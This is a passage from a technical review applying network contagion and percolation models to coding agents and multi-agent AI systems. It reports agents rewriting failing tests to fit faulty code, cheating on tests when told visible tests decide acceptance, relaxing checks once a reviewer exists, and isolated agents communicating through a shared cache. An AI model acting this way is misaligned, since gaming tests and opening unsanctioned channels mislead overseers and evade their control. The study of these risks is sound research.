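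Companies that run agents have much better data but rarely release it. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected many logs from agents working on public GitHub projects. It notes that Microsoft researchers had studied 13.5 million real-world conversations but published only aggregate figures. Outsiders may have to rely on such aggregates for some time.

### How bank researchers fill in missing links

Researchers who study banks often have the same problem. A bank's accounts usually show how much it has lent to other banks and borrowed from them in total, but not the individual loans. The classic solution is maximum entropy, which spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow. If bank i has lent a_i in total, bank j has borrowed l_j, and all loans add up to T, the estimated loan from i to j is

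x_ij = a_i l_j / T

with an adjustment to stop banks from lending to themselves. *Systemic liquidity contagion in the European interbank market* (2019) calls this the most reasonable assumption when nothing else is known about the market. But it makes every bank lend to every other, whereas real banks lend to relatively few.

The opposite approach is to look for the smallest number of loans that fits the totals. Suppose four banks have each lent 10 and four others have each borrowed 10. Each lender has actually made two loans of 5, and each borrower has two lenders. The table shows how many lenders fail if one borrower defaults and pays nothing.

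| Capital of each lender | Maximum entropy: four loans of 2.5 | Real network: two loans of 5 | Fewest links: one loan of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The maximum entropy map predicts no failures at a capital of 4, when two lenders would fail, and too many at a capital of 2. Acemoglu and colleagues described this pattern, in which networks with evenly spread debts absorb small losses and transmit large ones. The map with the fewest links predicts too few failures at a capital of 2 or 4, and it is the only map that predicts any at 6.

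Maximum entropy has tended to make banks look safer than they are. *Assessing systemic risk due to fire sales spillover* (2015) describes a comparison by Mistrulli, who had data on actual loans between Italian banks. The real network had few links, and the maximum-entropy reconstruction understated contagion. The same paper reports that Anand and colleagues overstated systemic risk when they reconstructed the German network with as few links as possible.

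Later methods are meant to fall in between. *Systemic Risk, Maximum Entropy and Interbank Contagion* (Andrecut, 2017) proposes a way to build sparse networks that, in simulations, estimated risk more reliably than maximum entropy did. *Reconstruction of Interbank Network using Ridge Entropy Maximization Model* (2020) adjusts the entropy method to produce fewer links and applies it to Japanese banks.

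Some methods generate many random networks that match the known totals only on average. According to *Critical density for network reconstruction* (2023), any one of these networks can miss the totals by enough to seriously bias an estimate of contagion when links are sparse, as they are among real banks.

### Partial maps of agents

The usual bias can reverse when the links carry information, because a single message can deliver a planted instruction in full. Suppose each agent sends 30 messages a day, and one agent in five obeys the instruction on first contact while the rest never do. If each agent writes to three others, the branching ratio is 0.6 and the instruction dies out. An analyst who knows only the total and assumes the messages go to 30 different recipients would estimate a ratio of 6.

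The error would almost disappear if every message had its own independent 2% chance of success, because the branching ratio would be about 0.55 with three recipients and 0.6 with 30. An analyst therefore needs to know how agents respond to repeated contact to judge how much the missing links matter.

Some agents might use a single tool for everything, and a map that spreads calls evenly across tools could hide the danger of an outage. If it showed every agent making a tenth of its calls to each of ten tools, losing one tool would look like a minor inconvenience.

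Maps of agents also lack a complete list of the agents that exist, whereas supervisors usually know which banks exist. Counts of agents range from 310 public A2A descriptions to hundreds of thousands of registered identities, many of them inactive. Methods that fill in missing links cannot add agents that are missing from the totals.

The most useful extra information may be how many partners each agent has. Researchers who study banks sometimes have this figure alongside the totals, and it rules out maps with far too many or too few links. A company could publish how many suppliers each of its agents uses without naming the suppliers. Until these counts are available, an analyst could build several maps that fit the same totals, from evenly spread to very sparse, and run the cascade model on each. If the results differ widely, the data cannot support a single estimate.

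Analyzing common shocks requires much less detail. If a provider disclosed how many agents ran on each version of its model, an analyst would know how many agents a faulty update could affect at once, without mapping any links between them.

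## A percolation threshold computed for coding agents

There are few public records of what agents do, but GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, records which files a coding agent edits and when. Russo used these records to calculate percolation thresholds for 472 projects, in the most complete application of percolation theory to agents so far.

A coding agent usually submits its work as a proposed change, which stays open until someone merges it into the project's main code or closes it. The nodes in Russo's network are these changes, not the agents that wrote them.

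### A fault that outlives its repair

Russo explains the mechanism with an example from billing software. A version with invented details goes like this:

1. Customers who spend €100 or more should get a discount. Agent A writes a change that gives it only to those who spend more than €100. No test tries exactly €100, and a reviewer merges the change.
2. Agent B is working on a change to the same file that prints the discount on invoices. It updates its copy of the code to include A's work, and one of its own tests, which expects a discount at €100, now fails.
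3. B assumes that the code is right and the test is wrong, so it rewrites the test and its invoice rule to match A's code.
4. Someone later corrects A's rule. Customers who spend exactly €100 now get the discount, but their invoices say that they don't.

Russo calls the third step incorporation. The fault has become part of B's change, so repairing A's change no longer repairs the whole program.

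If B's change had called A's code to get the discount, its invoices would have been wrong only until someone corrected A's rule. Many changes can fail together in this way, but repairing the one fault they share fixes them all. Russo doesn't count this as spread.

The crossing probability, q, is the product of three probabilities: that the second change is exposed to the fault, that it then incorporates the fault, and that tests and reviewers fail to catch it. If these were 50%, 20% and 30%, q would be 3%.

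### Thirteen repositories

Russo links two changes if they were open at the same time and edited at least one file in common. The data come from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 changes written by five coding products, with fuller records for popular projects. Russo's network covers 33,105 changes in 2,731 repositories, each holding one project's code.

Agents' changes often overlap in time but much less often share a file. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) found that 79.4% of the changes in the fuller records were open alongside another agent-written change. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) found that 42,600 of 577,045 pairs of changes open at the same time, about 7%, had a file in common. Russo's network also has 42,600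 links.

The average change therefore has only 2.6 links. But the variance of the degrees is 273, and one change has 731 links. The mean excess degree is the mean degree minus one, plus the variance divided by the mean:

κ = 2.574 − 1 + 272.79/2.574 ≈ 108

A fault that had just crossed a link would have 108 further links to cross, on average, because it would tend to arrive at the few changes that have very many links. This gives a threshold of 0.9% when all the repositories are pooled. But a fault in this network cannot pass from one repository to another, so Russo also calculated a separate threshold for each one.

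Most repositories have no defined threshold. In 2,259 of them, no change has more than one link, so a fault that crossed a link could not spread further. Many of these are small, since 1,621 repositories contain at most two agent-written changes. Among the 472 repositories with a threshold, the median is 56%.

Thirteen repositories have thresholds below 5%, and they contain 42.5% of all changes. One product wrote 95.9% of the changes in these repositories, compared with 65.8% of all changes. Russo doesn't name it, but it is almost certainly OpenAI's Codex, because Xu and colleagues attribute 21,799 of 33,596 changes to Codex and fewer than 5,000 to any other product. People may just use Codex more in busy repositories, and Russo had no human-written changes for comparison, so this doesn't show that Codex creates riskier networks.

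An operator could not have found the same thirteen repositories by counting changes. Russo tried seven simpler measures, including the number of changes and their mean degree, and the top thirteen repositories on each measure included at most six of the original thirteen. It is unknown whether the original thirteen are actually more prone to spreading faults.

### Whether a shared file is a route

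About 45% of the links involve no shared code files. In the repository with the most crowded network, 96% of the overlap is in documentation and in files that control automatic testing. Counting only code in that repository cuts κ from 283 to 25 and raises the threshold from 0.4% to 4%. Two agents that edit the same list of contributors are unlikely to spread a billing fault that way, but a false statement in shared documentation could mislead an agent that reads it. The main finding holds up fairly well when only code is counted. The threshold stays below 5% in ten of the thirteen repositories, which account for 41.2% of all the changes.

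Even editing the same code file may be a poor predictor of whether two changes affect each other. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked for pairs of changes that work separately but fail when combined, as when one agent renames a function that another agent's code still calls by its old name. Such failures differ from incorporation because neither change needs to contain a fault. They tested agents on 417 pairs of tasks from Django, a popular web framework, whose original changes had edited the same file. Only one of 834 runs produced such a failure, compared with 97% of runs on tasks designed to cause one. The Django tasks came from changes that people had already reviewed and merged, so the result probably understates how often unreviewed changes clash.

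Russo's network also misses some routes by which faults can spread. Subramanian and colleagues examined 167 pairs of changes that the version-control program Git could not combine automatically, and 79 of them had no edited file in common. This shows that changes can interfere with each other without editing the same file, although a failed merge is not a spreading fault. The network also leaves out faults that pass through calls from one file to another, messages between agents, and any new connections that agents create for themselves. Messages seem to be a smaller channel in these records, since agents posted 4,674 messages on changes they had not written, about one for every nine links.

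### Checks on simulated networks

Russo used 2,160 simulation runs to check whether large cascades begin where the formula predicts, at q = 1/κ. On networks with known thresholds, the simulated threshold was within 2% of the correct value when degrees followed a Poisson distribution and within 0.5% when every node had the same degree. On a network with power-law degrees, it was 6.4% too high, outside the 5% target.

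Other simulated networks matched the real data in how many files each change edits and how many changes edit each file. In these networks, large cascades began at a crossing probability 45% above the formula's threshold with 1,000 changes, and 14% above it with 100,000. Short loops may explain part of the gap. All the changes that edit one file are linked to one another, so a fault often reaches the same change by several routes.

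The simulations do not show that the formula always errs on the side of caution, because their networks were built without regard to dates or the boundaries between repositories, which gave each change 37 to 96 links on average instead of 2.6. Russo also gives an example in which the formula is far too optimistic. A tenth of the changes form a core in which each is linked to three others, chosen at random, and the rest form isolated pairs. Then κ is 0.5 and the threshold is 200%, which suggests that no fault could spread widely. But κ within the core is 2, so a fault that starts there can reach much of the core once q exceeds 50%.

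### The order of events

A fault can pass only from a change that already has it, but the network leaves this out. Suppose that changes A, B and C edit the same file. A is open on days 0 to 2, B on days 1 to 4 and C on days 3 to 5, and each merges on its last day. The network has two links, A–B and B–C. Suppose also that, as in the billing example, a change can pick up a fault only if it is still open when another change merges. The table shows the expected number of affected changes when q is 50%.

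| Fault starts in | Ignoring order | Respecting order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.75 | 1 |

Under this rule, each link runs only from the change that merges first to the one still open. If half of each change's links ran each way, the formula for one-way links would give about 54 onward links in the pooled data instead of 108, and the threshold would double. The threshold could rise much further if many of the hubs are changes left open for months. Such a change may overlap with hundreds of short-lived ones and pick up a fault from any of them, but it can pass the fault on only to changes that are open when it merges.

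Research on other networks suggests that the error can be large. Dorner, Šmite and colleagues (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, simulated how far information could travel through four weeks of code reviews at Microsoft, assuming that everyone remembered and passed on everything. Each person could reach an average of 29,660 others when the simulation ignored the order of the reviews, and 10,907 when it followed that order. In *Disease spread through animal movements* (2016), a study of the German pig trade, the corresponding averages were 23,154 and 17,187. *Unfolding accessibility provides a macroscopic approach to temporal networks* (2012) calls the share of routes that remain usable in time order "causal fidelity". Causal fidelity is about 37% in the Microsoft records and 74% in the pig trade. Nobody has yet published it for Russo's network.

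### The missing crossing probability

A threshold of 5% is alarming if q is 10% and harmless if q is 0.1%, but Russo could not measure q. A pilot on 20 linked pairs of real changes was meant to test whether a fault planted in the first change survived when the second was applied, but none of the pairs produced a measurement. Three pairs could not be reconstructed, three would not combine, and seven had nowhere suitable to plant a fault. In the other seven, the planted fault collided with the second change, the tests were already failing, or there were no tests.

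The design's deeper problem was that the second change was a recording, so it could not respond to the fault. In the billing example, by contrast, the fault spread because agent B responded to a failing test.

The closest evidence on incorporation comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested live agents. The agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects, where similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code without the security flaw 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was not. Across five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points. The gap was only about 8 points when three of the models built web applications beside other applications that they did not need to consult.

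Agents therefore seem to copy faults often from code they rely on, and much less often from code that is merely nearby. This pattern fits poorly with a model that gives every link the same q, and it doesn't settle how large q is. If incorporation were 35%, q would reach 5% only if the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance of escaping notice were about 14%, and neither chance has been measured.

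Faults can also spread from a merged change to changes that an agent starts later, a route that Russo's network leaves out. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three tasks on Python projects. The agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier work than when they built on human developers' code. One agent reused its own faulty logic, as in incorporation. But the gap disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, so most of it came from unrepaired faults rather than from code that was harder to build on.

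### What would show the model wrong

Russo's first proposition is that large cascades begin near q = 1/κ in repositories whose links are close to randomly wired. To test it, researchers would have to measure q separately and set the acceptable margin of error in advance. They would also have to measure clustering and time order beforehand, because otherwise they could blame any failed prediction on an unsuitable network. The model would be wrong for a repository with close to random wiring if planted faults stayed local when q was well above the threshold, or spread widely when q was well below it.

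The second proposition is that the threshold falls as a repository grows, if its largest hubs keep growing too. This requires degrees that follow a power law with an exponent below 3. Russo estimates the exponent at 2.12, but from only 155 changes in 18 repositories, and the plausible range is 1.69 to 3.87. Evidence that κ stays level as repositories grow would count against the proposition. A third proposition, which Russo calls a conjecture, is that rescaled cascade sizes near the threshold follow the same curve in small and large repositories.

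Overloaded reviewers could also cause a sudden rise in failures as agents took on more work, so such a rise would not confirm the model. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Russo proposes comparing repositories that have similar review capacity but different thresholds. Failures should start to rise sharply at different levels of simultaneous work if faults spread through shared files, but at about the same level if overload is the cause.

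Researchers first need to show that incorporation happens at all between changes like those in the network. Russo has designed an experiment in which an agent updates its code to include a planted fault and then finishes its own task. The researchers then repair the original fault and run a hidden test on the agent's work. If the work passes, it only depended on the fault and had not incorporated it. If that were nearly always the result, q would be close to zero and even a threshold of 1% would not matter.

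Russo also suggests that, once q is known, a team could accept new changes only while κ stays below 1/q. Another of Russo's examples shows a weakness in this rule. Four changes that are all linked to one another, plus two with no links, have a κ of 2 and a threshold of 50%. Linking the last two lowers κ to 1.7 and raises the threshold to 58%, although an extra link can never make a network safer. A team could therefore satisfy the rule by opening more changes with few links, without changing the group in which a fault could spread.

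## Whether fixed-network models hold when agents adapt

Russo gave every link the same fixed crossing probability, and nearly all the models described so far make similar simplifications. They assume that links stay in place during a cascade and that each node keeps the same rule, such as its threshold or its chance of catching a failure from a contact. Both assumptions are reasonable for a power cut that spreads in seconds. But an AI agent can switch contacts in the middle of a task, and what it has just read can change how it responds.

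### Healthy nodes that avoid infected ones

In 2006, Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius, in *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network*, let healthy people avoid the sick. At each step of their model:

1. An infected node infects each healthy contact with probability p.
2. An infected node recovers with probability r, after which it can catch the disease again.
3. For each link between a healthy and an infected node, the healthy node cuts the link with probability w and links to a random healthy node instead.

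An infected node therefore starts with about ⟨k⟩ links and has ⟨k⟩e^(−wt) left after t steps. A typical infection lasts 1/r steps. Adding up the node's links over that time and multiplying by p gives the number of others it infects, which equals one when

p* = w / [⟨k⟩(1 − e^(−w/r))]

Without rewiring, this threshold is r/⟨k⟩. The simulated networks had 100,000 nodes with an average of 20 links each, and r was 0.002, so the threshold was 0.0001. It rises to about 0.0005 if healthy nodes cut 1% of their links to infected nodes at each step, and to 0.015 if they cut 30%.

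However, healthy nodes replace the links they cut with links to other healthy nodes. This creates a densely connected group with its own hubs, and a disease that gets into the group can spread easily. Gross and colleagues ran one simulation with w = 0.3 and p = 0.008, about half the threshold. A few infected nodes could not have started an epidemic at that p, but an established epidemic kept going.

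The network therefore has two stable states over a range of p, one healthy and one infected, and its history determines which it is in. An operator who let p rise past the threshold would have to lower it well below that point to end the epidemic. A consensus among language-model agents can persist in a similar way, though the experiments showing this used fixed links. In the epidemic model, faster rewiring made epidemics harder to start but hardly reduced the size of established ones. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reports the same general picture in later versions of the model, including one in which healthy nodes reconnect to any node, infected or healthy.

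Rewiring also makes maps of a network go out of date. Gross and colleagues warned that the network at the peak of an epidemic can look very different from the one before it, which could make vaccinating selected nodes less effective, though they did not simulate vaccination. *Modeling complex systems with adaptive networks* (2013) cites work by Shaw and Schwartz in which vaccines controlled a disease significantly better when people changed their contacts than when the network was fixed. Adaptation may therefore help a control measure overall even if it makes a list of hubs obsolete.

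All of this depends on healthy nodes recognising infected ones, which is hard when wrong answers look normal. If agents noticed a faulty contact only a tenth as often, w would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 and the threshold from 0.015 to about 0.0015.

### Lenders that withdraw

Cutting links is harmless in the epidemic model because infected nodes need nothing from their contacts, but banks need each other's loans. *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* (Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, 2011) models how a loss of funding can spread from bank to bank, as it did in 2007 and 2008. The spread can start with a rise in "haircuts", the gap between what collateral is worth and what a lender will advance against it. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, gives a central role to hoarding, in which banks keep cash instead of lending it to one another.

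Suppose bank A borrows against securities worth 100. With a haircut of 5%, it can borrow 95. Its lenders become nervous and raise the haircut to 15%, so A can borrow only 85 and must repay 10. It has 4 in spare cash and calls in 6 that it had lent to B. B also has 4 in spare cash, so it calls in 2 from C, which can pay. Each bank's spare cash reduces the shortage passed to the next.

The shortfall stops shrinking if banks take back more than they need. If B is frightened and calls in 10 from C, then C is 6 short and may do the same to D. No bank has defaulted, and each has made itself safer by reducing what others owe it.

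The trouble also spreads in the opposite direction from a default, from creditor to debtor, so the arrows in a map of debts drawn only to study defaults would point the wrong way.

For AI agents, the effect of cutting a link depends on what the link carries. An agent that stops reading another agent's false messages resembles a healthy node in the epidemic model. A service that protects its capacity by refusing requests is more like a hoarding bank, because the agents that depend on it may fail.

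### Choosing links with the risk in mind

In both of those models, participants react once trouble has begun, but they may also consider the danger when they form links. In *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, Blume, Easley and colleagues studied participants who benefit from each direct link but may be hit by failures that reach them over several steps. They found that the networks that are best for everyone are just past the point where large cascades become possible. Participants settle on networks with slightly more links, which lose most of the possible benefit.

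This is because some of the harm from a new link falls on nodes that had no say in it. Suppose A is considering a link to C, which has an 8% chance of failing. Failures always spread across links, a node that fails loses 20, and the link is worth 2 to A and 2 to C. A's expected loss is 8% of 20, or 1.6, so it gains 0.4 and agrees. But A already has three other partners, and each of them now also faces an expected loss of 1.6. Even counting C's gain of 2, the link leaves the five nodes worse off by 2.4 in total.

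The same problem can affect spending on safety. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* presents a model in which owners of connected agents spend too little on preventing attacks, and the shortfall grows with the harm an agent's failure would do to others.

When failures are rare, people may form more links because each one seems to carry little risk, and the failures that do happen can then spread further. Common shocks can also encourage people to form more links. If the main danger is a fault in a model that every agent uses, an owner gains little protection by avoiding links to other agents, but those links could still spread a failure that began with a single agent.

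In *Network Formation Under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread*, Chen et al. describe a more favourable case. An attack on a random participant in their game can spread along links, and participants keep the network sparse because they fear catching it. When the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of participants, total welfare grows as fast as it would without attacks. This result concerns growth rates, so an attack could still destroy a large fixed share of the benefit. The result probably differs from that of Blume and colleagues because participants in this game benefit from everyone they can reach. One link to a large group therefore brings most of the advantage, and participants have less reason to add more.

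Letting participants choose their own links is therefore most likely to make a network safer when they need only a few links and bear most of the risk themselves. Neither condition holds for many owners of AI agents, because each extra tool or partner adds something useful and other companies could bear much of the harm from a failure.

### Agents with changing partners

Language-model agents that choose their own partners can create hubs. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports a test with 100 agents in which already prominent types of agent, sometimes the weaker models, attracted more and more links. Strengthening this tendency improved the group's work when it favoured the stronger agents and harmed it when it favoured the weaker ones. In percolation models, such hubs would also help faults spread.

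In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played a game in which an agent could pay 5 cents per contact to give each contact 10 cents. After each round, agents could add or drop a contact. Groups of cooperative models became more densely connected, while a less cooperative model, Gemma 3, lost links. In groups that mixed four models, the average agent on a random network went from 2.5 contacts to 5, out of a possible 7.

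The paper attributes higher cooperation on random networks to their structure. But the random networks began with far fewer links than one of the alternatives, which started with 6.25 contacts per agent, so the number of contacts could also explain the difference. The paper has no comparison with fixed links either.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Agents running on Llama 4 played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player can earn more by defecting than by cooperating. The networks had about 600 agents. In one version, each agent kept the same contacts throughout. In the other, the researchers changed the contacts at random each round but kept each agent's number of contacts the same. The table shows how often players cooperated, alongside results from an earlier experiment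 with people.

| Players and network | Fixed contacts | Changing contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People, even network | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama 4, even network | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| People, uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4, uneven network | 31.4% | 36.1% |

People cooperated less when their contacts kept changing. Agents also cooperated less on the even network, but they cooperated more on the uneven one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger contrast between people and agents. Human cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with changing ones, while the Phi model's rose from 28% to 50% and Gemma's fell only from 93% to 88%. Analysts therefore could not safely use human data to predict how agents would respond to new partners.

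The most detailed comparison is in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of simulated agents repeatedly tried to choose the same one of two words, and each agent remembered its last five interactions. The researchers used choice probabilities already recorded from four language models, which let them simulate up to 100,000 agents. They compared fixed networks with networks in which they reshuffled every link before each interaction.

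Reshuffling the links sped up consensus in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair and slowed it in three. Agents with fixed neighbours could settle on a local favourite that conflicted with the rest of the population. For the words "young" and "old", reshuffling had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Agents based on Llama 3.1 reached consensus in every run on two kinds of fixed network, both with few links per agent and little variation in that number, but never reached it when the links were reshuffled.

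These experiments show that fixed links can matter a great deal, but in all three the researchers changed the partners regardless of what the agents had done. This resembles code changes that open and close on their own schedule more than agents that avoid a failing contact. None of the experiments tested whether a failure spreads further when agents can change their links in response.

### How an agent's response changes

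An agent's behaviour can change with its memory, instructions and incentives, even though the trained model behind it usually stays the same during a task. Vaid found that agents carried a habit of cheating from one problem to the next within a conversation. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) found that agents' choices depended in regular ways on what they expected from their partners and what had been rewarded before.

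An operator can also change an agent's response on purpose. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that giving an agent a simple prior belief could change it from readily accepting a claim to never accepting it. Incentives can have less obvious effects. In the game studied by Fardnia and colleagues, agents cooperated 65% of the time under neutral instructions, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when told to maximise their own wealth.

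A model update can change every agent's rule at once. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine models on the same network with the same rewards and found very different levels of cooperation. Modified versions of two Llama models also behaved differently from the originals.

Suppose that agents obey a planted instruction 10% of the time and that the mean excess degree is 8, which gives a branching ratio of 0.8. An update that makes the model more obedient in general then raises the rate to 15% and the branching ratio to 1.2, although no link has changed and no agent has failed. The operator might notice nothing until the next planted instruction arrives. If a randomly chosen quarter of the agents used the updated model, the ratio would rise only to 0.9.

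### Measurements made under an old policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a general form of this problem, now called the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated from past behaviour may stop holding when a government bases a new policy on it, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. For example, past data might show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. If a government then raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect higher prices and set wages to match, and the extra jobs may disappear.

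A safety measure for agents could fall short for the same reason. Suppose agents catch 60% of the errors they receive and pass on the other 40%. An operator adds a reviewer that catches half of what gets through, and forecasts a crossing probability of 20%. But the agents' instructions now mention the reviewer, so the agents check less carefully and catch only 30% of errors. The actual crossing probability is then half of 70%, or 35%.

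One of Vaid's experiments suggests that this concern is realistic. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, even though they had seen no one else cheat. Without that statement, agents cheated in 4 of 68. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, so describing how their work would be checked was enough to change what they did.

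Attackers also adapt. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that an attacker can choose a target and method after seeing the defences, whereas nobody chooses when a faulty update happens. In its model, better detection pushes attackers towards irreversible harms. A crossing probability measured from past accidents could therefore be much too low for a deliberate attack.

### How long a measurement lasts

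Baumann and Starnini are more optimistic about prediction. They argue that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population, whereas people often behave differently in laboratories than elsewhere. If the agent's response also depends on memory or a persona, researchers can add these to the measurement step by step until the predicted cascades match full simulations. On this view, memory is another input to a stable rule that researchers can still measure.

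This answers part of the Lucas critique well. An operator can write a new policy into the agents' prompts and measure how they respond before adopting it, which a government cannot easily do with a population. The main obstacle is the number of situations to test. Adding five yes-or-no facts about an agent's history would multiply Baumann and Starnini's two million queries per post by 32, to 64 million, unless the researchers could safely test only a sample of the combinations.

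Russo is more cautious and argues that a crossing probability may no longer describe a connection once agents have changed how they use it. The probability may also depend on what the rest of the population is doing. In another of Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. If agents start to post warnings as cheating spreads, the crossing probability will fall during the cascade.

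Agents can also create links that nobody designed. Russo recounts that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared cache. Neither a map of their intended links nor tests of their responses to known contacts would have revealed this route. Russo recommends recording separately whether agents were allowed to use a connection, whether they used it, and whether they created or repurposed it. A connection missing from the records should count as unknown rather than absent.

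The case for probing is strongest for short cascades among agents whose models, prompts and contacts are all known. Probing can also handle model updates, because an operator can repeat the tests after each one. The case is weakest for attacks and unexpected links, because the operator does not know in advance what to test.

### Uses that survive adaptation

Finding the densely connected parts of a network is still useful when agents change how they respond, because it doesn't require knowing the probability that a failure will spread across a link. Russo suggests that teams identify the files that many open changes share, consider splitting them, and show each reviewer the other changes that overlap with the one under review. The network map has to be recent, since agents can create new hubs when they avoid failing contacts or choose their partners freely.

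A comparison between designs can also remain valid when agents change their behaviour. Suppose designs A and B are both random networks with Poisson degrees, and their branching ratios R are 0.8 and 0.4. Below the threshold, the expected size of a cascade in such a network is 1/(1 − R) nodes.

| | Expected cascade, design A | Expected cascade, design B |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 5 nodes | 1.7 nodes |
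| After crossing becomes 20% more likely | 25 nodes | 1.9 nodes |

The forecast for design A is now wrong by a factor of five, but design B is still safer. The ranking holds because the change affects both designs in the same proportion. The ranking might not hold if agents began to require several contacts before changing, since tightly linked teams can limit simple contagion, which needs only one contact, but help complex contagion, which needs several.

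Passaro and colleagues provide evidence both for and against relying on such comparisons. They measured what share of agents had to insist on a different word to overturn an established one. On the most uneven network, the median was 3% when those agents were the hubs, 16% when they were chosen at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. Hubs never needed a larger share than random agents, whichever model was used. But the ranking of networks depended on the model. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, the established word was easier to overturn on sparse networks than when all agents could interact with each other. With Llama 3.1, the reverse was true when the established word was the one the model preferred.

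Forecasts of cascade size are much less reliable. In design A, a 25% rise in the crossing probability would reach the percolation threshold. Complex contagions are hard to forecast even when nothing adapts. Tschofenig and Guilbeault cite a proof that predicting the spread of these contagions from the starting nodes' immediate connections is computationally intractable in general. An operator who needs a number for planning could run the model with a range of crossing probabilities and several plausible rules, but the forecasts may vary from a handful of agents to most of the population.
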